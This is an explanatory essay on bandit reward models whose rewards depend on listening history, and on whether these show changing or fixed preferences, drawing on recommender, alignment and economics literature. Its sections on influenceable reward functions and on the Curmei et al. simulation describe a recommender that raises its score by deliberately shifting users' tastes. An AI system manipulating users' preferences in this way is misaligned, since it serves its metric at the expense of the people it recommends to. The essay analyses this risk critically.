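# Do history-dependent reward models describe changing preferences or fixed preferences over histories?

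## Reward models with memory and the two ways to read them

Many recommender systems learn what to suggest next from how a person responds. The simplest mathematical models of this learning give each option a fixed value for the user. In history-dependent reward models, the reward from an option rises or falls with the choices that came before it. For example, a person can tire of a song by the fifth hearing in a row, or come to enjoy a style of music that sounded like noise two months earlier.

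A model like this can be read in two ways. On the change reading, a change in reward means that the user's preferences have changed. On the fixed reading, the user has one unchanging preference over whole sequences of consumption, and the reward changes only because a song's contribution depends on the sequence it is in. The equations and numbers are the same on both readings, but the readings can have different implications for what a system meant to serve the user should do.

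### Bandits and their rewards

The models come from the study of "multi-armed bandits". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains that the name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. In the basic version, a learning algorithm picks one of several options, called arms, in each of a set number of rounds. Its goal is to maximize the total reward over all rounds. Because it observes only the chosen arm's reward, it has to try arms that may turn out to be poor. The basic version also assumes that each arm's reward comes from a fixed probability distribution, so an arm with an average reward of 5 in round one still has an average reward of 5 in round one hundred, whatever happened in between.

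"Reward" here means whatever number the designer feeds to the learner. Slivkins's examples include a click on a headline, the money from a sale and a patient's health in a medical trial. The bandit in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025), which helps to build Spotify's home page, receives 1 if the user streams or otherwise engages with any of the shelves shown, and 0 if not. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), also about Spotify, uses a person's average engagement over the 60 days after a podcast recommendation, because immediate rewards push a system towards short-term goals such as clicks. A delayed reward need not be history-dependent, and this one isn't, because each user in the model gets a single recommendation. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate how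 much they had enjoyed a comic on a nine-point scale.

Of these, only the enjoyment score comes from asking users what they thought. Inferring a preference from a click requires a further assumption. That problem arises even when rewards never change, so we set it aside for now and assume that the reward measures what an evening's listening is worth to the listener.

### How the past gets into the reward

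Psychologists have found that repetition can make people like something more or less. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews several of these findings. In one experiment, people who saw pictures of made-up products rated the products' proportions about 0.2 points more attractive, on a seven-point scale, with each extra exposure. In another, listeners' reported happiness with a song dropped by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in.

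Satiation is a fall in reward from repetition that recovers with rest. A standard way to write it down comes from Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*. Every arm has its own copy of two equations:

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁) + zₜ₋₁

rewardₜ = b − λsₜ

The symbols are as follows.

- sₜ is the arm's satiation level at time t. It stays at zero until the learner has picked the arm for the first time.
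- uₜ₋₁ is 1 if the learner picked this arm in the previous round and 0 if it picked another.
- γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is the share of satiation that carries over from one round to the next. A high γ means slow recovery.
- zₜ₋₁ is random noise with mean zero, for everything else that makes a person more or less tired of a thing.
- b is the base reward, which a fresh arm pays.
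- λ, zero or more, sets how much each unit of satiation takes off the reward.

Without noise, a song with b = 6, γ = 0.5 and λ = 6 gives a reward of 6 on its first play. That play adds one unit of satiation, half of which remains the next evening, so a second play in a row gives 6 − 6 × 0.5 = 3. A third gives 1.5 and a fourth 0.75. If the app instead skips the song for one evening after its first play, the reward is 4.5 when the song returns. After two skipped evenings, it is 5.25. Each repeat lowers the reward by less than the one before, and recovery slows as the song nears its base reward.

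*A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2021) uses a different form of memory. The reward falls as an unbroken run of plays gets longer and returns to a default value as soon as the run ends.

*Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) instead studies rising rewards, where the expected reward never decreases and the step from one value to the next never grows. It separates "rested" arms, which change only when the learner picks them, from "restless" arms, which change with time whether or not anyone picks them. If a listener came to like a genre by hearing it, that genre would be a rested rising arm, a possibility Leqi and colleagues mention in the comics paper. But the examples Metelli and colleagues give are optimisation algorithms that get closer to the answer the longer they run, and athletes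 who improve in training. Neither example involves preferences, which suggests that the shape of a reward curve cannot establish whether it describes someone's preferences.

### Jazz, pop and two songs

Most of the argument from here on relies on two small examples. In the first, a music app plays either pop or jazz on each of six evenings. Pop always gives a reward of 5. The nth jazz evening gives a reward of 2n, so the first gives 2, the second 4, and so on.

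| Evening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop every evening: reward | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pop: running total | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Jazz every evening: reward | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Jazz: running total | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 42 |

Six evenings of jazz total 42, and six of pop total 30. The running totals are equal after the fourth evening, and jazz leads from then on. A learner that looks only one evening ahead compares 2 with 5, plays pop, and faces the same comparison the next evening, so it never plays jazz. Trying jazz briefly also does worse than playing only pop, since two evenings of jazz and four of pop total 26. Anyone who stopped playing jazz after two evenings would have data suggesting that it was a mistake.

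In the second example, the app has two songs. Each gives a reward of 6, or 3 if it also played the evening before. Alternating them for six evenings totals 36, while repeating one totals 6 + 5 × 3 = 21. This is satiation with a very short memory, because one evening off fully restores a song's reward and a third play in a row is no worse than a second. Looking one evening ahead is enough here, because the song that didn't play the evening before is always the better choice.

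Laforgue and colleagues give a starker case, in which one arm gives a reward of 1 when rested and almost nothing when repeated, while the other always gives zero. Over a long enough run, alternating is still the better strategy, even though half the rounds produce no reward. The zero-reward arm is useful only because playing it gives the other arm time to recover.

### The same numbers, read twice

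On the change reading, the app's choices changed the listener's tastes. She does not think much of jazz on the first evening and rates it 2, but five jazz evenings later she rates the same kind of music 12. These models give her a taste state, written θ, which sets how she rates the options at a given moment, and each jazz evening shifts it. The total of 42 therefore adds up six scores she gave while her standards were changing. It is not obvious what that sum measures, or whether the first evening's tastes or the last evening's should decide if the week went well.

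On the fixed reading, she has always ranked six evenings of jazz above six evenings of pop, just as someone might prefer completing a language course to watching television for a week, even if they find the first lesson dull. The 2 is what a first jazz evening adds to a history with no jazz, and the 12 is what a sixth adds to a history with five. She may not have known her ranking on the first evening, in which case she learned something about jazz or herself, but her ranking didn't change.

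Under the change reading of the two-song example, she prefers song A to song B on Monday night and B to A on Tuesday night, depending on what she has just heard, and her tastes keep flipping all week. Under the fixed reading, she likes variety, and every day she ranks sequences that alternate above sequences that repeat.

Most people will probably find the change reading more natural for the jazz and the fixed reading more natural for the songs. In their paper introducing rebounding bandits, Leqi and colleagues mention a diner who had pizza for lunch and would enjoy it less at dinner, and it would be odd to say that this person's taste in food had changed since noon. Yet the jazz and song examples have the same mathematical form. In each, the reward is a function of the current and past choices, and can be described using either a changing θ or a fixed ranking of histories. So if the examples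 seem different, it must be because of something outside the reward tables, such as how long the effect lasts or what causes it.

### Loose words in the literature

Most papers that propose these models don't state which interpretation applies, and their vocabulary switches between the two.

Leqi and colleagues had 78 people read the same 50 comics in one of two orders, either cycling through five genres or reading ten comics of one genre before moving to the next. Ratings differed with the order, and the difference was statistically significant for three of the five genres. Liberal political comics, for instance, scored 0.57 points higher on average in the cycling order. This is good evidence that rewards depend on history, at least over half an hour of reading comics. The paper concludes that "user preferences are not fixed". That follows if preferences are reward distributions, as the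 paper suggests in passing when it refers to "human preferences (reward distributions)". But a reader with a stable liking for variety would also rate the comics differently in the two orders, so the experiment rules out a fixed reward for each genre but not a fixed preference over sequences.

The same paper calls satiation a "particular form of evolving preference". The rebounding-bandits paper, by an overlapping group, is closer to the fixed reading in places. In it, Leqi and colleagues criticize recommendation algorithms for proceeding "as though user preferences were fixed in time", but then describe enjoyment as the result of an "intrinsic preference" and past exposures. The base reward b is constant in their equations, so preferences change in this model only if the word refers to b − λsₜ rather than b.

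Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) titled their paper *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, but they explain in a footnote that they use "evolving preference" and "long-term" effects interchangeably. In their model, a single hidden state, which they describe as the user's "happiness" with the system, multiplies the reward of every arm. They stress that the arms' inherent rewards do not change. A user who clicks less because a run of clickbait has made them unhappy with the whole site has not obviously changed their mind about any particular kind of content.

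*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) uses both readings. It describes preferences that change as a user goes down a "rabbit hole" of similar content, but its formal "preference model" is a fixed map from the history of past choices to a score for each item. The reward goes to the platform, as advertising revenue or watch time, so a rising reward doesn't necessarily mean the user is better off. Papers still describe preferences as changing. For example, *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) says that repeated recommendations "can change a user's latent preferences".

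The word "satiation" is also ambiguous. In the papers by Leqi and colleagues and by Laforgue and colleagues, satiation makes rewards fall. But *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2025) describes rewards that increase by smaller and smaller steps as "suitable to model satiation effects in recommendations". There the word seems to mean levelling off, and the reward never falls. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) studies phone prompts that remind people to get up and move. The prompts work less well with repetition and better after a pause, which is the same pattern as satiation, but the paper describes it as a change in how effective the prompt is. That seems right, because a person can stop noticing the prompt and still want to exercise as much as before.

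None of this undermines the papers' mathematics. An algorithm that chooses the next song needs a function from histories to numbers, and it works equally well whatever the function is called. Curmei and colleagues are unusually open about the gap between behaviour and preference. They write changes in behaviour as movements of a "preference vector". For one of their three effects, in which people return to whatever turned out better than expected, they say this translation requires an extra assumption because the original psychology concerned only behaviour.

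### Why it matters which reading is right

The choice between the two readings matters when someone uses the model to decide what a recommender should do. If the fixed reading is correct and the reward measures what the user values, the recommender serves her best by maximising total reward. The app should then play jazz from the first evening, and a learner that stays with pop serves her badly because it optimises for the short term.

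On the change reading, the total no longer settles which policy is best for the user, because there is no single scale for adding up the scores. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this with a model in which the user's reward function depends on θ, which the system can influence. The same event can then receive different scores under different values of θ. Judging which policy is best for the user therefore requires first deciding whether to count the scores she would give now or the ones she would give after the policy has run.

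The readings also differ on whether it is suspicious for a system to raise its own reward. Under the fixed reading, the app got from 2 to 12 by accepting some poor evenings to reach good ones that she wanted all along. Under the change reading, the app raised its score by changing the person who gives the scores. That may be harmless or even welcome, as good teaching often is, but it needs a justification other than the higher score.

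A simulation by Curmei and colleagues shows how easily this could go unnoticed. They modelled users whose tastes drift towards whatever they are shown, and built a recommender that keeps pushing them along by offering only content in the direction its estimate of their tastes has recently moved. This policy does worse than a standard one when users' tastes are fixed. When tastes drift, it does better on both engagement and variety of content, which a company might well use to check for problems. It does so by deliberately moving people's preferences, which Curmei and colleagues call arguably undesirable. That judgement assumes that the moving vector in the simulation represents what people prefer. If it represented a passing mood, or one stage in a sequence that the users had wanted from the start, the same results would look like good service.

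## Write the model in both forms

A short procedure is enough to write out any reward table under either reading. Writing the same table both ways shows what each reading adds to the numbers and how much of that the numbers support.

### A taste state and a rule for how it moves

The change reading needs a taste state θ, a rule for how θ moves, and a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each value of θ. To find a suitable θ, ask what someone would have to know about the past to work out every later reward. In the jazz example, the number of jazz evenings so far is enough, because pop evenings in between make no difference. The model is then:

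- θ starts at 0.
- θ goes up by 1 after a jazz evening and stays the same after a pop evening.
- R_θ(pop) = 5 and R_θ(jazz) = 2(θ + 1).

The listener prefers pop while θ is 0 or 1, and jazz once θ reaches 2. In the two-song example, θ only has to record which song played the evening before. In the satiation equations, θ is a list of satiation levels, one per song.

A modeller can easily choose a θ that contains too little information about the past. Dietrich (2012), in *Modelling change in individual characteristics*, gives the example of a very altruistic person who has a bad experience and becomes much less altruistic. If she had first had a good experience, she would have been just as altruistic as before but more settled in her altruism, and the same bad experience would have reduced it less. Her level of altruism therefore doesn't determine how the next experience will change it. Dietrich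 instead describes the person by a fuller "constitution", which determines both her present tastes and how they will respond to later experiences. A music app might also need a fuller θ if two listeners both rated jazz at 6, but one had discovered it last week and the other had loved it for twenty years.

### One utility over whole histories

The fixed reading needs a single utility function U(h), which gives a number to each full history h. The simplest recipe is to add up the rewards along the way. If k of the six evenings are jazz, the pop evenings contribute 5(6 − k) and the jazz evenings contribute 2 + 4 + … + 2k, which equals k(k + 1). So:

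U(h) = 30 − 4k + k²

There are 64 possible histories, but their utility depends only on k.

| Jazz evenings (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(h) | 30 | 27 | 26 | 27 | 30 | 35 | 42 |

On the fixed reading, the listener ranks a week with two jazz evenings lowest and a week of only jazz highest. For the two songs, U(h) is 36 minus 3 times the number of evenings that repeat the previous evening's song.

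Dietrich sets out the same translation for a consumer whose taste for wine or classical music depends on what she consumed earlier. Her utility in each period depends on her current taste. Adding up these utilities, with later periods discounted, gives a single utility function U over whole consumption paths. The taste state remains only as a step in calculating U.

In the fixed form, the totals matter only for how they rank histories. If no chance is involved, a total of 1,000 in place of the 42 would describe the same preference.

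### Dynamic Reward MDPs

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the change form a general definition, which builds on the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP is the standard mathematical description of a decision-maker whose actions affect the situations it faces later. It has four parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A, the set of available actions
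- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that step

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. The jazz example is not an MDP if the state leaves out the past, because playing jazz gives a reward of 2 on one evening and 12 on another, and nothing in the state accounts for the difference.

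A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a set Θ of possible values of θ. A family of reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′) replaces the single R, and the transition rule becomes T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), so an action can change the world, the person or both. In the jazz example, the outside world never changes, so S has a single member and only θ changes.

θ is deliberately defined to cover the person's whole "cognitive state", including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so it can change without a change in what she fundamentally wants.

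Each R_θ can also evaluate events while the person is in some other taste state. On the sixth jazz evening, the listener has θ = 5 and rates the music 12, but R₀, the reward function she started with, still gives it 2. The definition doesn't determine which rating counts, so to get an optimal policy, someone has to add an objective U(ξ), which assigns a number to every trajectory ξ, the complete record of states, taste states and actions. If U(ξ) scores each evening by the listener's tastes on that evening, six evenings of jazz total 42, more than pop's 30. If it scores every evening by her tastes on the first one, they total 12, less than pop's 30.

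### Turning a moving reward into a static one

Once someone has chosen U(ξ), the problem can be written without a changing reward function. Theorem 2 of *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* states that for any DR-MDP and any U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP, with one static reward function, that has exactly the same optimal policies. The proof constructs this MDP as follows.

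1. Replace each state with the record of everything so far. On the fourth evening, the state might be "pop, jazz, jazz", along with the value of θ at each point.
2. Let the transition rule add the latest action and its result to the record. What happens next now depends only on the current record and the action, so the Markov condition holds.
3. Set the reward to zero on every step except the last. On the last step, pay U(ξ) for the completed record.

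Every trajectory then earns a total of exactly U(ξ), because the other terms in the sum are all zero. A given policy produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities in both problems, so it has the same expected score in both, and a policy that is optimal in one is optimal in the other. (This requires that policies in the original problem can also consult the whole record. Otherwise the new problem would allow strategies that the old one did not.)

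For the jazz example, the new MDP has 63 records at which the app must choose a genre. The reward is zero for the first five evenings. On the sixth, it is 42 if every evening was jazz or 30 if every evening was pop. If the objective is the sum of each evening's own ratings, a much smaller MDP also works. Its state needs only the current θ, which takes six values, and the app receives R_θ each evening as before. The paper leaves open which other objectives allow a similarly reduced state.

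The theorem shows that the fixed form is always available, since the construction works for any objective over trajectories and any rule for how θ changes. For the same reason, it can't show that the user has a fixed preference over histories. The proof assumes an objective U(ξ) and rewrites it as a static reward. For the same listener, scoring each evening by that evening's tastes gives a static reward that favours jazz, while scoring every evening by the first evening's tastes gives one that favours pop. Both constructions are valid, but at most one of these rewards can represent her ranking of histories. The paper acknowledges that the reduction doesn't help choose U(ξ), and it expresses doubt that a person must have one "true reward function" at all.

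The translation works in the other direction too. Given any utility over full histories, a modeller can let θ be the history so far and define R_θ to be zero until the last evening, when it equals the utility of the completed history. So the fact that a model can be written with a changing θ is no better evidence of changing preferences than Theorem 2 is of fixed ones. Spohn makes a related complaint in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* about the decision trees that economists use for people who foresee changes in their own preferences. Two situations can have identical trees, with the same probabilities and utilities, and still seem to call for different choices. Spohn concludes that the trees leave out something that a rational decision depends on.

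Random noise makes the fixed form harder to interpret. In the satiation equations, noise also moves the satiation levels, so a list of the songs played no longer determines the rewards. The record has to include θ too. The fixed preference then becomes a ranking of what she heard together with how her tastes happened to change, which is a stranger preference to attribute to someone than a liking for variety.

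### What a log of ratings leaves open

An app that played jazz on all six evenings has a log of six jazz ratings, rising from 2 to 12. The log has no pop ratings for those evenings, so the claim that she would still have rated pop at 5 comes from the model. Even a complete log, with ratings of both genres at every value of θ, would not show whether her preferences changed or she had fixed preferences over histories.

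Suppose that we divide every rating she gives after her first jazz evening by 5.

| Jazz evenings so far (θ) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz, original rating | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Pop, original rating | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Jazz, rescaled | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Pop, rescaled | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking of jazz and pop within each column is unchanged, so she still prefers pop for the first two jazz evenings and jazz from then on. But six evenings of jazz now total 10. Six evenings of pop still total 30, because a listener who never hears jazz stays at θ = 0, where the ratings are unchanged. The week with the highest total is therefore now all pop instead of all jazz.

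The problem remains even if we preserve the size of the gap between jazz and pop on each evening. If we instead subtract 3 from every rating after the first jazz evening, all the gaps stay the same, but six evenings of jazz total 27, which is again less than the total for pop. Adding ratings across evenings therefore assumes that ratings from different taste states share a scale, including its zero point. A learner that plans for the whole week needs this assumption, but one that looks only one evening ahead doesn't, because it compares ratings only within a column.

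A fixed rating scale, such as the nine-point scale in the comics experiment, doesn't guarantee that the numbers keep the same meaning. Someone who has become a keen jazz listener may be more demanding, and give a 6 to a performance she enjoys more than the one she gave a 7 last month. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* says that summing each moment's ratings requires the contested assumptions that utility adds up over time and that one can compare a person's evaluations at different times. The paper adopts the first for all the objectives it considers and tries to stay neutral on the second. It also points out that letting people adjust their ratings to reflect what is at stake could start a contest between earlier and later selves. An earlier self could exaggerate her dislike of a change to prevent it, and the later self could exaggerate her approval in response,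 with no obvious limit to the exaggeration.

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker leans towards describing the preferences as changing. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he uses a model where past consumption shapes tastes, and he treats utilities under different taste states as not comparable because "they simply represent different preferences".

The problem remains under the fixed reading. The original and rescaled ratings produce different utilities over the 64 histories, one with all jazz ranked highest and the other with all pop. To find out which utility is hers, if either is, someone would have to ask her to compare whole weeks, or to say how poor a Monday she would accept to get a better Saturday.

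Records of choices, like ratings, can leave it unclear whether tastes have changed. In *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, Donaldson and Selden (1981) analysed a consumer who spreads her money over three periods and whose tastes change after the first. To put numbers on their example, suppose she has $100 and plans in the first month to spend $40, $30 and $30. By the second month she cares more about spending soon, so she divides the remaining $60 into $40 and $20. Someone who had wanted to spend $40, $40 and $20 all along would buy the same things at any prices, because both people spend fixed shares of their money. They would differ only in their first-month plans, which receipts don't record.

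Donaldson and Selden conclude that purchases generally can't confirm or refute taste change unless one first restricts the preferences a person might have. In their example, tastes change with the date rather than with past consumption, but the same difficulty arises in both cases. Whether the two consumers' purchases match depends on the form of their utility functions. Kannai, Selden and Wei (2015), in *On Integrability and Changing Tastes*, note that demand from changing tastes often fails the standard conditions for a single utility function to explain it. They add that where both kinds of explanation fit, one can never tell which utilities generated the demand.

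### Pollak's counterexample

One possible way to avoid comparing ratings is to wait until the user's tastes settle down, then treat whatever she settles on as her preference. Economists studied a version of this idea for habits. Suppose that prices and income stay the same, and a consumer's purchases each month shift her tastes the next month until her purchases stop changing. Her long-run demand is the amounts she settles on for each combination of prices and income. A long-run utility function is one fixed ranking of baskets of goods that would lead someone without habits to buy those same amounts.

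Sometimes there is such a function. Imagine someone who spends $90 a month on jazz and pop tracks at $1 each. Every month she maximises

log(jₜ − ½jₜ₋₁) + log(pₜ)

where jₜ and pₜ are the numbers of jazz and pop tracks she buys that month. The term ½jₜ₋₁ is her habit: the more jazz she bought last month, the more she needs this month to get the same satisfaction. She doesn't plan for the effect on later months. With no habit to begin with, she buys 45 of each. The next month she wants about 56 jazz tracks and 34 pop tracks, then 59 and 31, and over time she approaches 60 and 30. A person with no habits and the fixed utility 2 log(j) + log(p) would buy 60 and 30 straight away, and the two would also agree in the long run at other prices and incomes.

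von Weizsäcker (1971), in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*, had conjectured that habit-driven demand has a long-run utility function behind it. His theorem covered only two goods. Pollak (1976), in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, gave a counterexample to the general conjecture. Pollak assumed that habits are linear, as in the example above, where the habit is a fixed fraction of last month's purchases. He also assumed linear Engel curves, which means that a graph of the amount bought of any good against income is a straight line. Under these assumptions, he proved that a long-run utility function exists if and only if the long-run demand is the steady state of short-run demand from an additive utility function.

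An additive utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each good, like the two logarithms above. It leaves out cases where the goods interact, as when sheet music is worth more to someone who is also paying for piano lessons. In such cases, a consumer's purchases can settle down predictably without any fixed ranking of baskets that explains them.

Pollak's result is a serious problem for inferring a user's preference from her settled behaviour, but it is not a counterexample to the fixed reading, because a long-run utility function ranks baskets of goods, while U(h) ranks histories. In the two-song example, no fixed ranking of the songs fits a listener who always prefers the one she didn't just hear, but "36 minus 3 for each repeat" ranks all her histories. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) describes a version with three baskets, in which a person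 prefers B when she is used to A, C when she is used to B, and A when she is used to C. Each switch is an improvement by her tastes at the time, but three switches return her to the basket she started with.

In the 2005 paper, von Weizsäcker proved that a long-run utility function exists for any number of goods if there are no circles like this, where a path of improvements returns to its starting point, and some further conditions hold. These include that goods are divisible and that where people settle doesn't depend on the tastes they began with. The function ranks one basket above another exactly when a path of improvements leads from the second to the first. So whenever Pollak's consumers have no long-run utility function, at least one of von Weizsäcker's conditions must fail.

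The jazz example fails the condition about starting tastes. A listener who always picks what she prefers that evening will play pop forever if she starts at θ = 0, and jazz forever if she starts at θ = 2. An app that treated her settled listening as her real preference would classify her as a pop fan or a jazz fan depending on whether she had happened to hear two evenings of jazz beforehand.

Finding a long-run utility function wouldn't establish the fixed reading either. The woman buying tracks ends up making the purchases that maximize 2 log(j) + log(p), but she never used that function to choose, and in the first month she would have chosen differently from someone who did. To use his long-run ranking as a measure of progress, von Weizsäcker has to add his Improvement Axiom, which states that people prefer a path of improvements to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes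 will change along the way. That is already a preference over histories, though a much more limited one than U(h), which has to rank every history against every other.

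## Sort the causes of a changing reward

A listener's rating of jazz might rise from 2 to 12 because she learned to follow the music, found out something that makes it more interesting, or came to enjoy a sound she used to dislike. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about which of these count as changes of preference. The ratings fit both the change reading and the fixed reading, so the most promising way to choose between them is to find out why the ratings changed.

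### Stigler and Becker's case for fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They admitted that they couldn't prove directly that tastes are like this, and asked readers to judge the assumption by how much behaviour it explains.

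Stigler and Becker distinguish the goods people buy from what people ultimately want them for, which they call "commodities". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. Households produce commodities from goods, time and skill, and the fixed utility function ranks the commodities, not the goods.

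Their main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, and he put this down to a change in the man. Stigler and Becker explain it without one, using two equations (in slightly simplified notation):

Mⱼ = f(tⱼ, Sⱼ)

Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

M is the music appreciation a person produces in period j, t is the time she spends listening, and S is her skill as a listener, which they call music capital. Her skill depends on her past appreciation and on E, her education and other background. With more skill, she gets more appreciation from each hour of listening. They call this a "beneficial addiction".

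The jazz example fits their account with very little adjustment. Suppose each evening is one unit of time, appreciation is skill multiplied by time, and the listener's skill starts at 2 and grows by 2 with every jazz evening. If she always values a unit of appreciation at 1, jazz is worth 2 to her on the first evening and 12 on the sixth. The state θ still counts her jazz evenings, but it now represents her listening skill, and what she wants from music never changes.

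What changes is the cost of getting it. A unit of appreciation takes half an evening at first and a twelfth of an evening by the end of the week. Stigler and Becker call the full cost of one more unit its shadow price:

shadow price = w/MP − A

Here w is the value of her time, MP is the extra appreciation she gets from extra time, and A is the value of the time she will save later because listening today improves her skill. In the jazz week, starting with jazz instead of pop gives her 3 less on the first evening but 2 more on each of the five jazz evenings that follow, so the week's total is 7 higher. On the last evening, A is zero because she has no later evenings in which to save time. Stigler and Becker expect A to fall with age too, because older people have fewer years in which to use new skill. Music may therefore be less addictive for them than for the young.

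In their account of heroin, by contrast, the user wants "euphoria", heroin is one of the inputs, and each experience of euphoria leaves her less able to produce it in future. Suppose one dose a day at first gives her 6 units of euphoria, but some months later each dose gives only 2. She now takes two doses and gets 4 units. The price of a unit in heroin has tripled, from a sixth of a dose to half a dose, but she has cut her euphoria by only a third, so she needs more heroin than before. Economists call such demand inelastic, because it responds weakly to price. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes the addiction, not the reverse, as people usually assume.

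They use "harmful" addiction to mean only that consumption lowers the stock. On their account, someone who foresaw this and still used heroin would be worse off if the authorities stopped her.

The heroin case shows a problem with treating consumption as reward. An app that logged doses would record a doubling, which looks like a growing liking, while the user was getting a third less of what she wanted. Advertising raises a similar problem. Stigler and Becker argue that an advertisement leaves tastes alone and changes how much people believe they get from a product, "correctly or incorrectly". In their account, a false advertisement therefore counts as a change in price. So a recommender may mislead a user even if it leaves her tastes unchanged.

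### Bradley's three models

Much of the disagreement is about whether fundamental preferences have to stay fixed. Nobody disputes that derived preferences change. If a commuter prefers the 8:15 train because she believes it is faster, her preference is derived from another preference plus a belief, and she will drop it when the timetable changes. If someone keeps asking her for reasons, she will presumably reach a fundamental preference, something she just likes and doesn't derive from other preferences.

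*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) compares three models that differ in what they hold fixed. Suppose that tonight's jazz will be either melodic, which our listener would rate 8, or harsh, which she would rate 0.5. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it will be melodic, so her expected rating is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2, and she prefers pop, which she rates 5. Each model explains differently how she could come to prefer jazz.

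- **Classical conditioning** explains every change by new information. She learns that tonight's jazz is melodic, and her expected rating rises to 8.
- **Jeffrey conditioning** also lets her underlying beliefs shift. She grows more confident in the app's choices without learning anything for certain, and now gives melodic jazz a 70% chance. Her expected rating is 5.75.
- **Generalised conditioning** also lets her fundamental desires change. She still thinks there is a 20% chance that the jazz is melodic, but she would now rate harsh jazz 6. Her expected rating is 6.4.

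She switches from pop to jazz in all three cases, but her fundamental preferences change only in generalised conditioning. An app that recorded only the switch couldn't distinguish between the three explanations.

Bradley argues that the assumptions required to keep tastes fixed can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they are supposed to replace, and no better constrained by evidence. This seems a fair criticism of the heroin model, which needs an unobserved stock of euphoric capital and a suitably inelastic demand. Stigler and Becker have a partial answer, because economists can measure the elasticity independently. Their theory implies that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will reduce addicts' use only slightly, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one will reduce it a lot. But someone whose craving had grown would probably also keep buying after a price rise, so a weak response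 to the tax wouldn't show that her tastes had stayed the same.

However, allowing tastes to change doesn't explain why they change. Bradley's Bayesian model describes how the rest of a person's preferences should adjust once some have changed. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic and neglects an important mechanism of change. Someone who uses the model to describe the jazz listener still has to explain what changed her tastes.

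### The cost of describing options more finely

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, examine a general strategy for keeping preferences fixed. A theorist describes the options in enough detail for a person to have a single ranking of them, then attributes any apparent change in her preferences to new information about which detailed option she will get. For example, "jazz" might be split into "jazz that I can follow" and "jazz that I can't", with the first always ranked above pop and the second always below it.

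Dietrich and List accept that this works for some changes but doubt that it works for all. If every change comes from information, the person has to update by Bayes's rule, so she must have been aware of every relevant outcome beforehand and given it some probability. This is a demanding assumption about a listener who had never heard of free jazz until the app played it.

A single fixed ranking of histories also implies dynamic consistency, meaning that a person ranks continuations the same way in advance as she does once the earlier part of the history has happened. Dietrich and List give the example of a man fighting alcohol addiction who won't enter a bar because he predicts that the wine inside will tempt him. He expects to rank the same drink differently an hour from now, without having learned anything new about it. A defender of fixed preferences could reply that he dislikes the effort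 of resisting, and so has always ranked an evening of successful resistance below an evening at home. That makes his choice consistent, but only by also distinguishing histories by the effort of resisting.

These distinctions produce many histories. The jazz week already has 64, and thirty evenings would have more than a billion. Dietrich and List object that it is psychologically implausible for a person to have beliefs and preferences about all the refined options. The theory keeps the simple assumption of fixed preferences by attributing a much more complicated mind to the person.

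But Dietrich and List's own account also keeps something fixed. They suppose that a person has a stable ranking of combinations of properties, and that only the properties on her mind affect her preferences at a given moment. Someone might rank cakes that are both sweet and healthy first, then healthy ones, then sweet ones. When she is thinking only about sweetness, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a plain, healthy one, but when she is also thinking about health, she prefers the healthy one. Dietrich and List call this a change of preference. Stigler and Becker could point to the stable ranking and say that her tastes haven't changed. So part of the dispute is about which level of a person's psychology the word "preference" refers to.

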